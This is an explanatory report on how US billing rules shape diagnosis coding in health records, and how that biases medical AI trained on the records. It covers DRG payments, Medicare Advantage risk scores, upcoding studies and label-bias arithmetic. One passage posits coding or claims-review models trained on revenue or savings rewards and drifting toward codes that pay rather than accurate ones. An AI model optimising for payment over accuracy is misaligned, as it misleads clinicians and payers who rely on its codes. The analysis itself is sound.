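# How billing incentives in health records affect what medical AI models learn

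## How a medical visit becomes a record, a code and a payment

A health record is the account that clinicians keep of a patient's illnesses, test results and treatment. In the United States, it is also the evidence for the bill. Insurers pay hospitals and doctors based partly on the diagnoses and complexity of care that the record supports, and the federal government pays some insurers according to how ill their members appear in the records. The people who write and code records therefore have both financial and medical reasons for what they include.

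Developers of medical AI train their models on the same records. Some models predict diagnoses, while others draft clinical notes or propose billing codes. If payment rules change what goes into a record, they can also change what a model learns from it. Researchers have measured the effect of payment rules on records for years, but they have much less direct evidence about the effect on models.

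### From a blood test to a bill

GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the usual process. A clinician takes notes during the visit and writes them up as a summary afterwards. A medical coder reads the summary and the rest of the chart, then assigns standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services the clinician provided. The codes go on a claim, the request for payment sent to the insurer. AI scribes now listen to visits and draft the notes, and coding tools read the record and propose codes. Some newer coding products do this without a human coder.

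Ruth, an invented patient, gives birth vaginally and bleeds more than usual. Her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, was 12.0 grams per deciliter when she arrived and is 8.6 the next morning. She is pale, and dizzy when she stands up. Her doctor starts her on iron and orders another blood count for the following day. She does not need a transfusion.

So far the record holds a number and a prescription but no diagnosis. A coder may not supply one from a lab value alone; a clinician has to write it. Diagnosis codes come from the ICD, the standard classification of diseases, and the clinician's wording affects which code applies, even though Ruth's condition is the same. AHA Coding Clinic's *Acute on Chronic Blood Loss Anemia* (2019), official coding advice from the American Hospital Association, assigns "acute blood loss anemia" to D62, acute posthemorrhagic anemia.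 Chronic blood loss anemia is coded as D50.0. "Blood loss anemia" with neither adjective also gets D50.0, according to RapidClaims' *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a reference page from a coding software vendor. If the doctor writes only "Hb 8.6, start iron", the coder cannot code anemia at all.

Her doctor writes "acute blood loss anemia", and the coder enters D62 as a secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the admission.

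How that affects the bill depends on the hospital's payment system. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays most hospitals a fixed amount per admission. Software called a grouper assigns each admission to a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, which determines the amount. The *ERRATA* for the current version of the grouper, published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists everything the assignment depends on: the principal diagnosis, certain secondary diagnoses, procedures, age, sex and discharge status. The grouper therefore uses Ruth's code but not the hemoglobin test behind it.

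The secondary diagnoses that matter are those CMS counts as a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major one (MCC). Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* (2025), a vaginal delivery without sterilization or a surgical clearing of the womb goes to DRG 805 if there is an MCC, DRG 806 if there is a CC but no MCC, and DRG 807 if there is neither. D62 acts as a CC when it is a secondary diagnosis, according to RapidClaims. A CC does not count if the principal diagnosis is on its exclusion list, according to CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026). This exclusion evidently does not prevent D62 from counting for deliveries, since *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Blue Cross insurers' data arm, attributes extra maternity spending to D62. The code therefore moves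 Ruth's admission from DRG 807 to DRG 806.

Each DRG has a weight, and the hospital's payment is roughly the weight times a base rate. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price list reproduces the federal weights for fiscal year 2026: 0.6742 for DRG 807 and 0.7540 for DRG 806. The national base rates for that year were $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, as given in WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary of the payment rules. Together they come to $7,276.76, so:

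- without D62, 0.6742 × $7,276.76 ≈ $4,906
- with D62, 0.7540 × $7,276.76 ≈ $5,487

The code raises the payment by about $581, or 12%. If Ruth had delivered by cesarean, the weights would have been 0.9588 without the code and 1.1168 with it, and the code would have added about $1,150. Hospitals that review obstetric charts record this anemia especially often in cesarean deliveries, according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, an article in the billing trade press.

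These dollar figures are illustrative. Medicare adjusts the base rate for local wages and several other factors, and it pays for very few births. Medicaid (the state-run insurance for people on low incomes) and private insurers pay for most births, often using DRGs but at their own rates. The weights also change every year. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, and CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) has the new table.

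A single CC is enough to reach DRG 806, and another adds nothing. If Ruth's chart already contained a different CC, D62 would not change the hospital's payment, and nobody would have a financial reason to make sure it was recorded. An MCC would still raise the payment by moving the stay to DRG 805, which has a weight of 1.0792. The pressure to record a given diagnosis therefore depends on what else is in the patient's chart, which matters for anyone who trains a model on such records.

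### Who gains from a fuller record

Under DRG payment, the hospital gains and the patient's insurer pays. Two other payment routes reward different entries in the record.

Doctors who see outpatients usually earn a fee for each visit. The fee depends on the evaluation and management (E/M) level, which is the billed complexity of the visit. Suppose that two months after the birth Ruth goes to her family doctor because she is still tired. The doctor looks at her latest blood count, decides that the anemia has not resolved and prescribes a different iron preparation. A note that records all of this can support a higher level than one that reads "tired, continue iron", though both could describe the same fifteen-minute visit. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and coding (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), points out that the extra revenue goes directly to clinicians and health systems. Insurers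 try to keep levels down. The article reports that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically cutting many claims at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them.

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, an insurer earns more when a member's risk score is higher. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, multiplied by a score computed from the member's age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other characteristics. A score of 1.0 represents average expected costs. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a think tank, explains that CMS groups diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs, and gives some of those categories a payment weight. Within a family of related diseases, the more severe category generally replaces the milder one, so that one illness does not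 count twice. CMS uses one year's diagnoses to set the next year's payment, whatever care the member then needs.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. With those two conditions on record, his final risk score is 0.912 and the plan receives $10,943 for him. The insurer then reviews his chart, finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, and submits that code too. His score rises to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911, an 18% increase with no change in his health.

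His doctor may get none of the gain, because Dai and colleagues note that clinicians share in it only where their contract with the plan passes some of it on. Insurers therefore do much of the searching for diagnoses themselves, through chart reviews and questionnaires about members' health. KFF notes that a condition found by questionnaire can count toward payment even if nobody treated it that year. In traditional Medicare, by contrast, doctors only need to report the diagnoses that support the service they are billing for. Two equally sick people can therefore have records of quite different length because of the insurance they chose. This is called a difference in coding intensity, which is the number or severity of diagnoses recorded for patients of equal health.

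The same code can also affect one payment route and not another. D62, the code for acute posthemorrhagic anemia, can raise a hospital's payment for an admission without affecting an insurer's risk score. It belongs to no HCC in any of the Medicare models covered by the *Acute posthemorrhagic anemia* page of HCC Buddy, a lookup tool for coders. A Medicare Advantage insurer therefore has reason to dispute the secondary diagnoses on a hospital's claim while searching its members' charts for diagnoses that raise its own payments.

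### Upcoding, fuller recording and under-recording

It is tempting to treat every code that brings in money as suspect. Consider three more women on Ruth's ward:

- Beth has the same hemoglobin, the same dizziness and the same iron tablets as Ruth, but her doctor wrote "Hb 8.6, start iron" and nothing more. The coder enters no D62. This is under-recording: she has the condition and the code is missing.
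- Carol's chart began like Beth's. The hospital's documentation staff noticed the lab value and asked the doctor what it meant, and the doctor added "acute blood loss anemia". Her D62 is legitimate fuller recording.
- Dee's hemoglobin went from 11.9 to 10.8. She felt well, and nobody treated her or repeated the test. A prompt on the screen suggested the diagnosis and the doctor accepted it. This is upcoding, the recording of a higher severity than the patient's condition or care supports.

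Ruth, Carol and Dee look identical on the claim, and Beth looks identical to a woman who hardly bled. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need the series of blood counts, the symptoms, the treatment, and ideally some record of how the diagnosis got into the note. Reviewers would still disagree about borderline cases. Wennberg and colleagues compare coded anemia with transfusions, which claims data record reliably, but Ruth did have anemia and had no transfusion.

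People with money at stake disagree about how often each case occurs. Dai and colleagues consider under-recording common because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions, understate how hard a decision was, or skip the specific wording that coding rules require. The hospital side uses this argument too. HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, responded to the Blue Cross report with an article quoting a commentator who says that capturing such diagnoses more accurately "does not necessarily represent upcoding". That is correct, but it can't settle whether a particular hospital is upcoding, because we would expect D62 to rise with either many cases like Carol's or many like Dee's.

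Dai and colleagues use "upcoding" more broadly, to mean documenting additional diagnoses that raise a risk score or billing a higher visit level based on the documented complexity, whether or not the patient's condition supports it. By that definition, Carol's code might count if she were in a risk-adjusted plan and the diagnosis carried a payment weight. By the narrower definition it doesn't, because she has the disease.

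Carol's case is difficult for anyone using records as data because her code is true but is in the record because of payment. American Action Forum makes a related point about risk scores, that a valid diagnosis can still mislead if one group of patients had its charts searched for it and the comparison group did not. A model trained on many thousands of records needs codes that are comparable across patients as well as individually accurate.

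### How a payment objective can enter a model

Four training methods are common in medical AI. The simplest is training on labels. The developer collects past cases, each with inputs (age, lab values, perhaps the text of notes) and a label, which is the value the model should predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, whether or not the labels describe the patients accurately.

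Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and the writers' habits. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as transcripts of visits paired with the notes that doctors signed afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, and a person, a formula or another model scores it. This score is called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

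A payment objective is the aim of raising what someone is paid or, for an insurer, lowering what it pays out, as distinct from describing or improving health. A model can "pursue" such an objective in a much more ordinary sense than being greedy, and this could come about in three ways.

Billing incentives can affect a model through its prediction target. Two hospitals with identical patients might record the diagnosis code D62 at different rates, in 5% of deliveries at one and 15% at the other, which has an active documentation team. If a developer trains a model to predict "anemia after childbirth" with D62 as the label and the hospital as an input, the model will give a woman at the second hospital about three times the risk of an identical patient at the first. Those predictions will be correct against the labels, because the model has learned to predict whether the code is recorded.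 Other models predict spending directly. The formula behind the Medicare risk score is one of these, and CMS fits it to spending in traditional Medicare, then applies it to Medicare Advantage members. KFF observes that this pushes payments above expected costs, because diagnoses are coded more intensively in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare.

Billing incentives can also reach a model through the text it imitates. A doctor might tell a colleague that Ruth is "a bit anemic after the bleed", but the phrase "acute blood loss anemia" appears in her chart partly because it leads to the right code. A language model trained on many charts like this can learn, without any information about DRGs, that the phrase tends to follow a low hemoglobin after a delivery. When it drafts the note for somebody like Dee, it may well repeat the phrase.

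Billing incentives can affect a model most directly through the reward used to train it. A developer could reward a coding tool for the revenue its codes bring in. Rewarding codes that human coders accept, or that insurers pay without objection, would create some of the same pressure if higher-paying codes are more likely to be accepted. An insurer could train a claims-review model on the savings from the claims it rejects, which would instead push the model toward finding too little illness.

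A model's outputs can lean toward what payment favored without the model having any intent, concept of money, or preference about who gets paid. The routes differ in what happens when the rules change. If CMS took D62 off the CC list, a model that had learned the phrase from old notes would keep writing it, because its training doesn't depend on this year's payment table. A model still being trained on a revenue reward would gradually stop proposing the code and shift toward whatever paid instead. All of these influences may act on one product, such as a language model pretrained on clinical text, fine-tuned on notes that doctors wrote with billing in mind, and trained on a reward from users whose employer watches revenue.

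## How payment rules change which diagnoses are recorded

A hospital that starts recording more complications may be responding to payment rules, but it may also have sicker patients or more careful notes. To show that payment caused the increase, researchers need a case where the payment for a code changed while the patients stayed similar.

### Hospitals and the price of a complication

Medicare changed its payment rules in 1988, and *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) measures how hospitals responded. Until then, about 40% of diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) came in pairs. The better-paid DRG in each pair was for patients who were 70 or older or had complications, and the other was for younger patients without complications. A hospital received the higher payment for a 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat even if nobody recorded a complication.

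Analysis then suggested that uncomplicated patients cost about the same to treat at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices. The hospital now had to record a complication to get the higher payment for that 75-year-old. Prices rose by an average of 11% for the top DRGs and fell by 6% for the bottom ones, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Dafny's work.

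Dafny studied a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Medicare paid more for patients with complications, and this price gap had widened more for some illnesses than for others. Hospitals shifted more patients into the higher-paying DRG for the illnesses where the gap had widened more. Sicker patients are a poor explanation for that pattern, since complications would have had to increase most for those same illnesses. The recoding brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year, and for-profit hospitals did more of it. Dafny found little sign that hospitals treated the affected patients more intensively or admitted more of them.

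Dafny calls this upcoding, but we can't determine from the study's design how many of the new complications were false. Before 1988, hospitals had no financial reason to record a complication in a patient over 70 in these DRGs. Some of the increase could therefore be real complications that hospitals had previously left out, like Carol's anemia on the maternity ward.

Under-recording is largely not a problem with birth weight, because hospitals weigh every baby. Under the payment system that Germany introduced in 2003, the fee for treating a newborn depends partly on birth weight and jumps at fixed thresholds. A premature baby recorded at just under 1,500 grams can bring in considerably more than one recorded at just over. The economists Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein found in 2015 that recorded weights had bunched just below such thresholds after the system came in. Earlier under-recording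 can't explain this, and neither can illness, which wouldn't make weights cluster just below a billing threshold. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) cites the German study as evidence of bill inflation. Few diagnoses can be tested this clearly, because most depend on a clinician's judgment and have no measurement to compare with the record.

### Recorded severity rises for several reasons at once

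Most changes in coding happen gradually, without a sudden change in price, and their causes are harder to separate. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues) examined nearly 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin from 2011 to 2019. Stays coded at the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, while the average length of stay remained about 4.9 days.

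The researchers wanted to know how many top-severity stays hospitals would have recorded in 2019 if they had kept their 2011 coding habits. For each illness or procedure, they took the early records and estimated how the chance of a top-severity code depended on the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurer, existing conditions and length of stay, and on the hospital. They then applied those relationships to later patients. (Hospitals switched to a new edition of the ICD partway through, so the researchers started again from 2016 and assumed that coding habits had not changed between 2015 and 2016.)

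The model predicted 19.4 stays per 1,000 residents for 2019, 13% more than in 2011. Hospitals recorded seven additional stays per 1,000 residents. Changes in the patients and hospitals accounted for 2.2 of these, and the model did not explain the other 4.8, which are the "up to two-thirds" in the title. Crespin and colleagues associate the unexplained part with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

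They describe their estimate as an upper bound because the data lacked test results and other chart details, so some patients may have been sicker than the model could account for. But the control for existing conditions could make the estimate too low. It is computed from recorded diagnoses, and it rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by another 19% between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals were also recording those conditions more fully, the model would count part of a coding change as worse health. The researchers chose a measure that overlaps little with the CC and MCC lists, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

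Crespin and colleagues also use "upcoding" for any systematic shift toward documenting higher severity, even when the documentation is accurate. They cite an estimate, based on Medicare's own error testing, that the fraudulent upcoding such testing can detect cost Medicare's hospital program about $650 million a year. Because this is much less than the $4.6 billion they associate with the rise in Medicare coding since 2011, they infer that fraud explains a minority of that amount. However, error testing would miss a false diagnosis with convincing paperwork, so $650 million may be too low.

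A diagnosis can be recorded more often for several reasons at once. Among patients admitted for heart failure and shock, the share of stays coded as "acute on chronic diastolic (congestive) heart failure" rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. It is implausible that this form of the disease became nearly eight times as common in three years. The code can raise a stay to the highest severity level, which gives hospitals a reason to use it. But official guidance in 2017 also explained how to specify the type of heart failure, and some doctors may have begun to record what they already knew.

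The unexplained increase also varied by state, from 3.6% of all stays studied in New York to 14.5% in Washington. Hospital records pooled from several states may therefore reflect quite different coding habits.

### The cost of writing a complete record

A hospital may leave out a legitimate diagnosis because documenting it takes too much staff time. If software reduces that time, recorded severity can rise even though the patients and the prices are the same. Crespin and colleagues report that the share of hospitals using certified electronic records grew from 28% in 2011 to 96% in 2019, which could explain part of the increase they found.

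Gowrisankaran and colleagues tested the idea on an earlier reform. Until late 2007, a chronic disease usually counted as a CC. Medicare then began to require, in most cases, a new acute illness or an acute flare-up of the chronic one. In 2006, 77.7% of admissions had at least one CC under the old criteria, but only 40.3% would have had a CC or MCC under the new ones. After the reform, hospitals needed more specific notes to justify the better-paid codes, and electronic records make such notes easier to produce and find.

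The researchers compared hospitals that already had electronic records with hospitals that did not, before and after the reform. Those with electronic records increased their share of top-coded stays by 2.0 percentage points relative to the others. The increase came entirely from medical admissions, where it was 2.67 points. The share fell by 1.87 points for surgical admissions, and the researchers attribute this to surgeons' more limited use of the software.

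Software could have produced these results by making diagnoses easier to document or by making bills easier to inflate. Diagnoses that lower payment help distinguish the two explanations. In late 2008 Medicare began to penalize hospitals for certain preventable complications acquired during a stay, such as a urinary infection from a catheter. Hospitals with electronic records responded by reporting more of these complications than before, relative to other hospitals, even though doing so cost them money in the short run. Easier documentation explains this better than bill inflation does. Fear of audits may also have contributed, since a hospital that concealed such complications risked being caught later.

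Before the 2007 reform, hospitals used a top code more often when its extra payment increased, much as Dafny had found. After the reform that relationship disappeared, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that documentation costs had become the more important influence on coding. If these costs matter as well as revenue, anything that lowers them can change the records even when prices are stable. This is one reason to watch what happens as AI scribes spread.

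### The same patients under public and private insurance

Medicare Advantage allows another kind of comparison, because similar people are covered under two payment systems at the same time. Private plans might attract sicker or healthier members, so comparing the two systems' average risk scores would be misleading. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton therefore studied whole counties in a 2020 paper. When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the health of the county's whole Medicare population should stay about the same, whoever moves. If the county's average risk score rises, the way diagnoses are recorded must have changed.

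In the first year after people joined a private plan, their risk scores rose about 6% faster than scores in traditional Medicare, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual status report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. In the second year, they rose about 2% faster.

Other researchers have checked recorded diagnoses against evidence that payment is less likely to influence. MedPAC cites work by Oseran and colleagues, who used lab results and medical records to compare people of the same age and sex. They found that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues, also cited by MedPAC, found that Medicare Advantage plans reported obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often.

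Meyers and colleagues followed primary care doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which work under contracts that pay more when patients' risk scores rise. According to MedPAC, risk scores for the doctors' Medicare Advantage patients were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. The patients did not use correspondingly more care, and risk scores computed from their prescriptions did not rise. The patients therefore probably did not become a third sicker, but they could have had mild or longstanding conditions that their doctors had previously left off claims.

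Part of the difference comes from missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare, where doctors gain little by listing every illness. These omissions also distort the risk formula, because CMS fits it to traditional Medicare's records. For example, if a patient has both diabetes and kidney disease but the claim lists only diabetes, the formula attributes some of the cost of treating the kidney disease to diabetes and sets the payment for diabetes too high. A private plan that records both conditions receives that inflated payment and a separate one for the kidney disease. Neither set of records can be used to check the other's accuracy.

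### How much of the payment gap comes from coding

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%. News reports often attribute the whole amount to exaggerated diagnoses. Most of it has another cause:

- Favorable selection adds $57 billion. Private plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, and this would be a problem even if plans and traditional Medicare coded identically.
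- Coding intensity adds $22 billion.
- Before those two effects, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

(KFF puts the coding share for 2026 at $28 billion, which is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

To reach the $22 billion, MedPAC first estimates that risk scores in private plans are about 10% higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts every private plan member's score by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, which leaves scores about 4% too high. The 10% figure is more relevant for training a model on these records, because the cut changes what the government pays but removes no diagnoses.

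The insurance industry disputes the estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS staff analysis that put the coding effect at only 1.5% to 2%. KFF explains that the CMS analysts calculated how much of the effect would have remained in 2022, after the 5.9% cut, if today's risk formula had applied then. Coding intensity tends to grow over time, so an effect of that size in 2022 is compatible with 4% in 2026.

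Industry groups also object that MedPAC relies too heavily on people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs*. That criticism applies to the $57 billion estimate for selection. For coding, MedPAC compares private plan members with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and assumes that the two groups are equally sick on average. If private plan members are sicker, the coding estimate is too high. The county, prescription and laboratory studies make it unlikely that worse health explains the whole difference.

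Coding intensity also varies widely among insurers. In 2024, it ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it at the ten largest insurers. A developer who uses data from one insurer can't assume that the national average applies.

### How insurers add diagnoses

Insurers use what they already know about a member to look for unrecorded diagnoses. Someone who fills insulin prescriptions probably has diabetes, so if no claim mentions it, the insurer has good reason to check. Some insurers send doctors a form listing suspected diagnoses and pay them for completing it, or for each diagnosis the doctor submits. Two other methods, health risk assessments and chart reviews, account for about half of the coding intensity that MedPAC measured for 2023.

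In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks about a member's health and looks for problems that earlier visits missed. Patil and Graham explain in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* that insurers often hire outside companies to conduct these assessments by video or in the member's home. A home visit may reveal a condition that needs care, but it may also produce a diagnosis that is based mainly on the member's recollection or is for an illness that is no longer active.

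MedPAC found 5.7 million condition categories in the 2022 records that appeared in an assessment and nowhere else that year. These made up a third of all the categories that assessments identified, and they led to $15 billion in payments in 2023. The diagnoses may be correct, but the records contain no sign that anyone was managing the illnesses, so a model can't learn much about the illnesses from those records.

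About 80% of that money came from assessments during annual wellness visits or a member's first Medicare checkup, although home visits get most of the public attention. By that count, home visits accounted for roughly $3 billion. Patil and Graham cite government estimates of $7.5 billion a year for home assessments, so the share from home visits remains uncertain.

Chart reviews add more diagnoses, which claims can omit for ordinary reasons. The doctor may have mentioned a condition in the notes but not billed for it, or the claim may have run out of spaces for codes. MedPAC found 9.0 million condition categories in 2022 that only a chart review supported, and these led to $24 billion in payments in 2023.

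Insurers almost always used chart reviews to add diagnoses rather than delete them, according to a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general that Patil and Graham cite. Even if every added diagnosis is correct, searching only for missing diagnoses leaves false ones in the record. MedPAC notes that some insurers and their contractors also appear to choose which charts to review by expected revenue, sometimes using AI. Two equally incomplete charts may therefore have different chances of being corrected.

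### Settlements, lawsuits and audits

MedPAC describes lawsuits that accuse UnitedHealth, Anthem and other companies of searching charts for new codes without checking the accuracy of those they had already submitted. Some of the suits also allege that an insurer knew its diagnoses lacked support in the chart. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million in a recent settlement. Other recent cases over insurers' coding include Aetna's $117.7 million settlement and a suit that Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in 2026.

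These cases show which practices the authorities suspect, but they don't establish how common those practices are or that the companies did what their accusers allege. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding the facts, and a complaint gives one side's account. The size of a settlement also reflects legal risk and bargaining, so we can't infer from it how many diagnoses were false.

Audits give more direct evidence because a reviewer checks whether the chart supports each diagnosis. Of 90 federal audits completed between 2011 and 2013, 71 found net overpayments, according to preliminary results obtained by reporters. MedPAC points out, however, that audits and estimates of coding intensity measure different things. A well-documented diagnosis passes an audit but still adds to coding intensity if doctors in traditional Medicare would have left it out. Unsupported diagnoses fail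 an audit but don't raise coding intensity if they are equally common in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare.

CMS has been trying to audit more plans and to apply the error rate in a sample to a plan's wider membership. In September 2025, a federal court struck down the rule for applying sample error rates more widely on procedural grounds, and CMS has filed a notice of appeal.

### What V28 changed

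CMS has also changed which diagnoses raise a plan's payment. The current risk formula, version 28 (V28), replaced V24 in stages between 2024 and 2026. It dropped some diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did, and limited the payment for others.

CMS dropped angina, a type of chest pain, from its payment model. Angina appeared 2.5 times as often in the fifth of private plan contracts with the highest coding intensity as in traditional Medicare. Private plans also recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare and diabetes with complications far more often. V28 gives all three levels of diabetes the same weight, so an insurer no longer gains by moving a patient from one level to another, though it still gains by recording diabetes at all.

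In the MedPAC analysis *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, Johnson calculated 2024 risk scores under both the V24 and V28 formulas. People in private plans scored 18% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9% higher under V28. The gap generally shrank most for the insurers that had coded most intensively.

Johnson applied both formulas to the same diagnoses, which doctors and insurers had recorded in 2023, so this result does not show that the distortion in the records halved. The extra codes for angina and vascular disease were still there, but V28 gave many of them no weight. A model trained on those records would learn from all of the codes, including those recorded for a payment that no longer exists.

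Growth in coding intensity itself may have slowed. Measured by the old formula throughout, coding intensity grew by 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, compared with about 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023. However, MedPAC warns that the pandemic distorted some of the earlier figures, and a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

V28 also left many incentives in place. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that had contributed most to the difference between private plans and traditional Medicare. The codes V28 excluded accounted for 30% of the difference in coding rates. The other 70% came from codes that still count toward payment, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity.

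Insurers will probably shift their attention to those codes. When CMS removed diagnoses from an earlier formula in the mid-2010s, MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster while the new version was being phased in. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI products designed for V28.

### The rule on unlinked chart reviews

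Under the newest restriction, CMS will stop counting diagnoses from unlinked records. These are chart-review records that, unlike others, don't identify the visit at which a clinician dealt with the condition. CMS proposed the change in January 2026 and finalized it on April 6, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026).

The rule applies to 2027 payments. CMS added an exception for people who switch from one Medicare Advantage insurer to another, whose unlinked diagnoses will still count. It expects the rule to lower average payments by 1.53%. Without the exception, the expected reduction would have been 1.78%. CMS also proposed refitting the risk formula to newer data, but decided to keep the existing version of V28 for another year.

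The rule does not affect most chart-review diagnoses. KFF found that unlinked records supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022. V28 had also already reduced the value of some of the most common ones, such as vascular disease. Insurers can work harder to link diagnoses to visits, and the diagnoses they link will count again. They may also keep submitting unlinked diagnoses, even though these will no longer raise most members' risk scores, so the codes can still appear in the data that developers use.

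## What prediction models learn when recorded diagnoses are the target

To train a model to predict a disease, a developer needs to know which past patients had it. Usually nobody has examined every patient for that purpose, so the developer uses the diagnosis codes in the record as labels. Those labels include codes that payment rules encouraged and leave out conditions that nobody had a reason to write down.

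### What the model estimates

Let D be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the patient's record contains the diagnosis and 0 if not. Let X be the information the model can use about the patient, such as age, lab values and the hospital. A doctor wants to know P(D | X), the probability that a patient with those characteristics has the disease. But standard training rewards a model for matching how often the label occurs, so with enough data, a model trained on recorded diagnoses estimates P(R | X), the probability that such a patient's record contains the diagnosis.

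Two rates link these probabilities. The recording propensity, s, is the probability that a person who has the disease also has it in the record. The rate of unsupported codes, u, is the probability that a person without the disease has the code anyway. Both can depend on X. Writing p for P(D | X):

P(R | X) = s·p + u·(1 − p)

Subtracting p gives the model's error:

P(R | X) − p = u·(1 − p) − (1 − s)·p

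Unsupported codes raise the model's average prediction by u·(1 − p), and missing codes lower it by (1 − s)·p, where p is the share of patients who have the disease, s is the share of those patients who get the code, and u is the share of other patients who get it. When a disease is rare, even a low rate of unsupported codes matters, because so many patients without the disease could receive one. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and clinicians record every case, but 1% of the other patients get the code too. The model's average prediction is then 1.99%, about double the true rate. Missing codes alone would halve the average prediction only if clinicians left out half the cases.

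If s and u are the same for everybody, the predicted risks are wrong but the ranking of patients is still right, as long as people with the disease are more likely to get the code than people without it. A hospital could still use the model to decide which tenth of its patients to test. The ranking can be wrong when s or u varies with the model's inputs.

Payment rules can cause that kind of variation. A hospital has less reason to record anemia in an obstetric chart that already contains another CC. A model that uses the patient's other diagnoses as inputs could learn that women with another complication are less likely to have anemia, when they are only less likely to have the code. (This is a hypothetical case, though it follows from how the DRGs work.)

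In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) note that hospitals have incentives both to under-report and to over-report diagnoses, and they discuss the resulting errors as label noise. Errors that follow a payment rule don't average out over many patients as random errors do, though the word "noise" may suggest otherwise. A larger dataset only lets the model learn them more precisely.

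### Two hospitals with the same amount of disease

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the same disease. Staff at the first hospital record the disease's code for 90 of those 100 patients and for 60 patients who don't have the disease. Staff at the second record it for 40 patients who have the disease and for nobody else. The first hospital's records contain 150 codes for the disease, and the second's contain 40.

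A model that can identify the hospital, and has no other useful information, predicts a 15% risk at the first hospital and a 4% risk at the second, though the true risk is 10% at both. If a care program had room for half of the 2,000 patients and chose those with the highest scores, it would take everyone from the first hospital and no one from the second. It would reach 100 of the 200 sick patients, the same number expected from random selection, but all the patients it missed would be at the second hospital.

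The usual test of a model would not reveal the problem. Developers set aside some records during training and later compare the model's predictions with the labels in them. About 15% of the first hospital's patients and 4% of the second's would have the code in those records, matching the model's predictions, so the model would look accurate. A model that correctly predicted 10% at both hospitals would appear wrong at both.

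Removing the hospital from the inputs works well in this example, but only because the 60 unsupported codes happen to nearly offset the 70 missing ones. With 190 codes among 2,000 patients, the model would predict 9.5% for everybody, close to the true rate of 10%. Real records also contain other clues to the hospital, such as its routine tests and the wording of its note templates, and a model with many inputs may be able to use them instead.

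### Measuring the gap with blood tests

To measure the recording propensity, researchers need to know who has a disease regardless of whom doctors chose to test. UK Biobank, a research project, makes this possible for a few conditions. It enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and took their blood under a fixed protocol, whether or not they had symptoms. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand et al., 2026) compared the blood results with the medical records of 186,449 participants.

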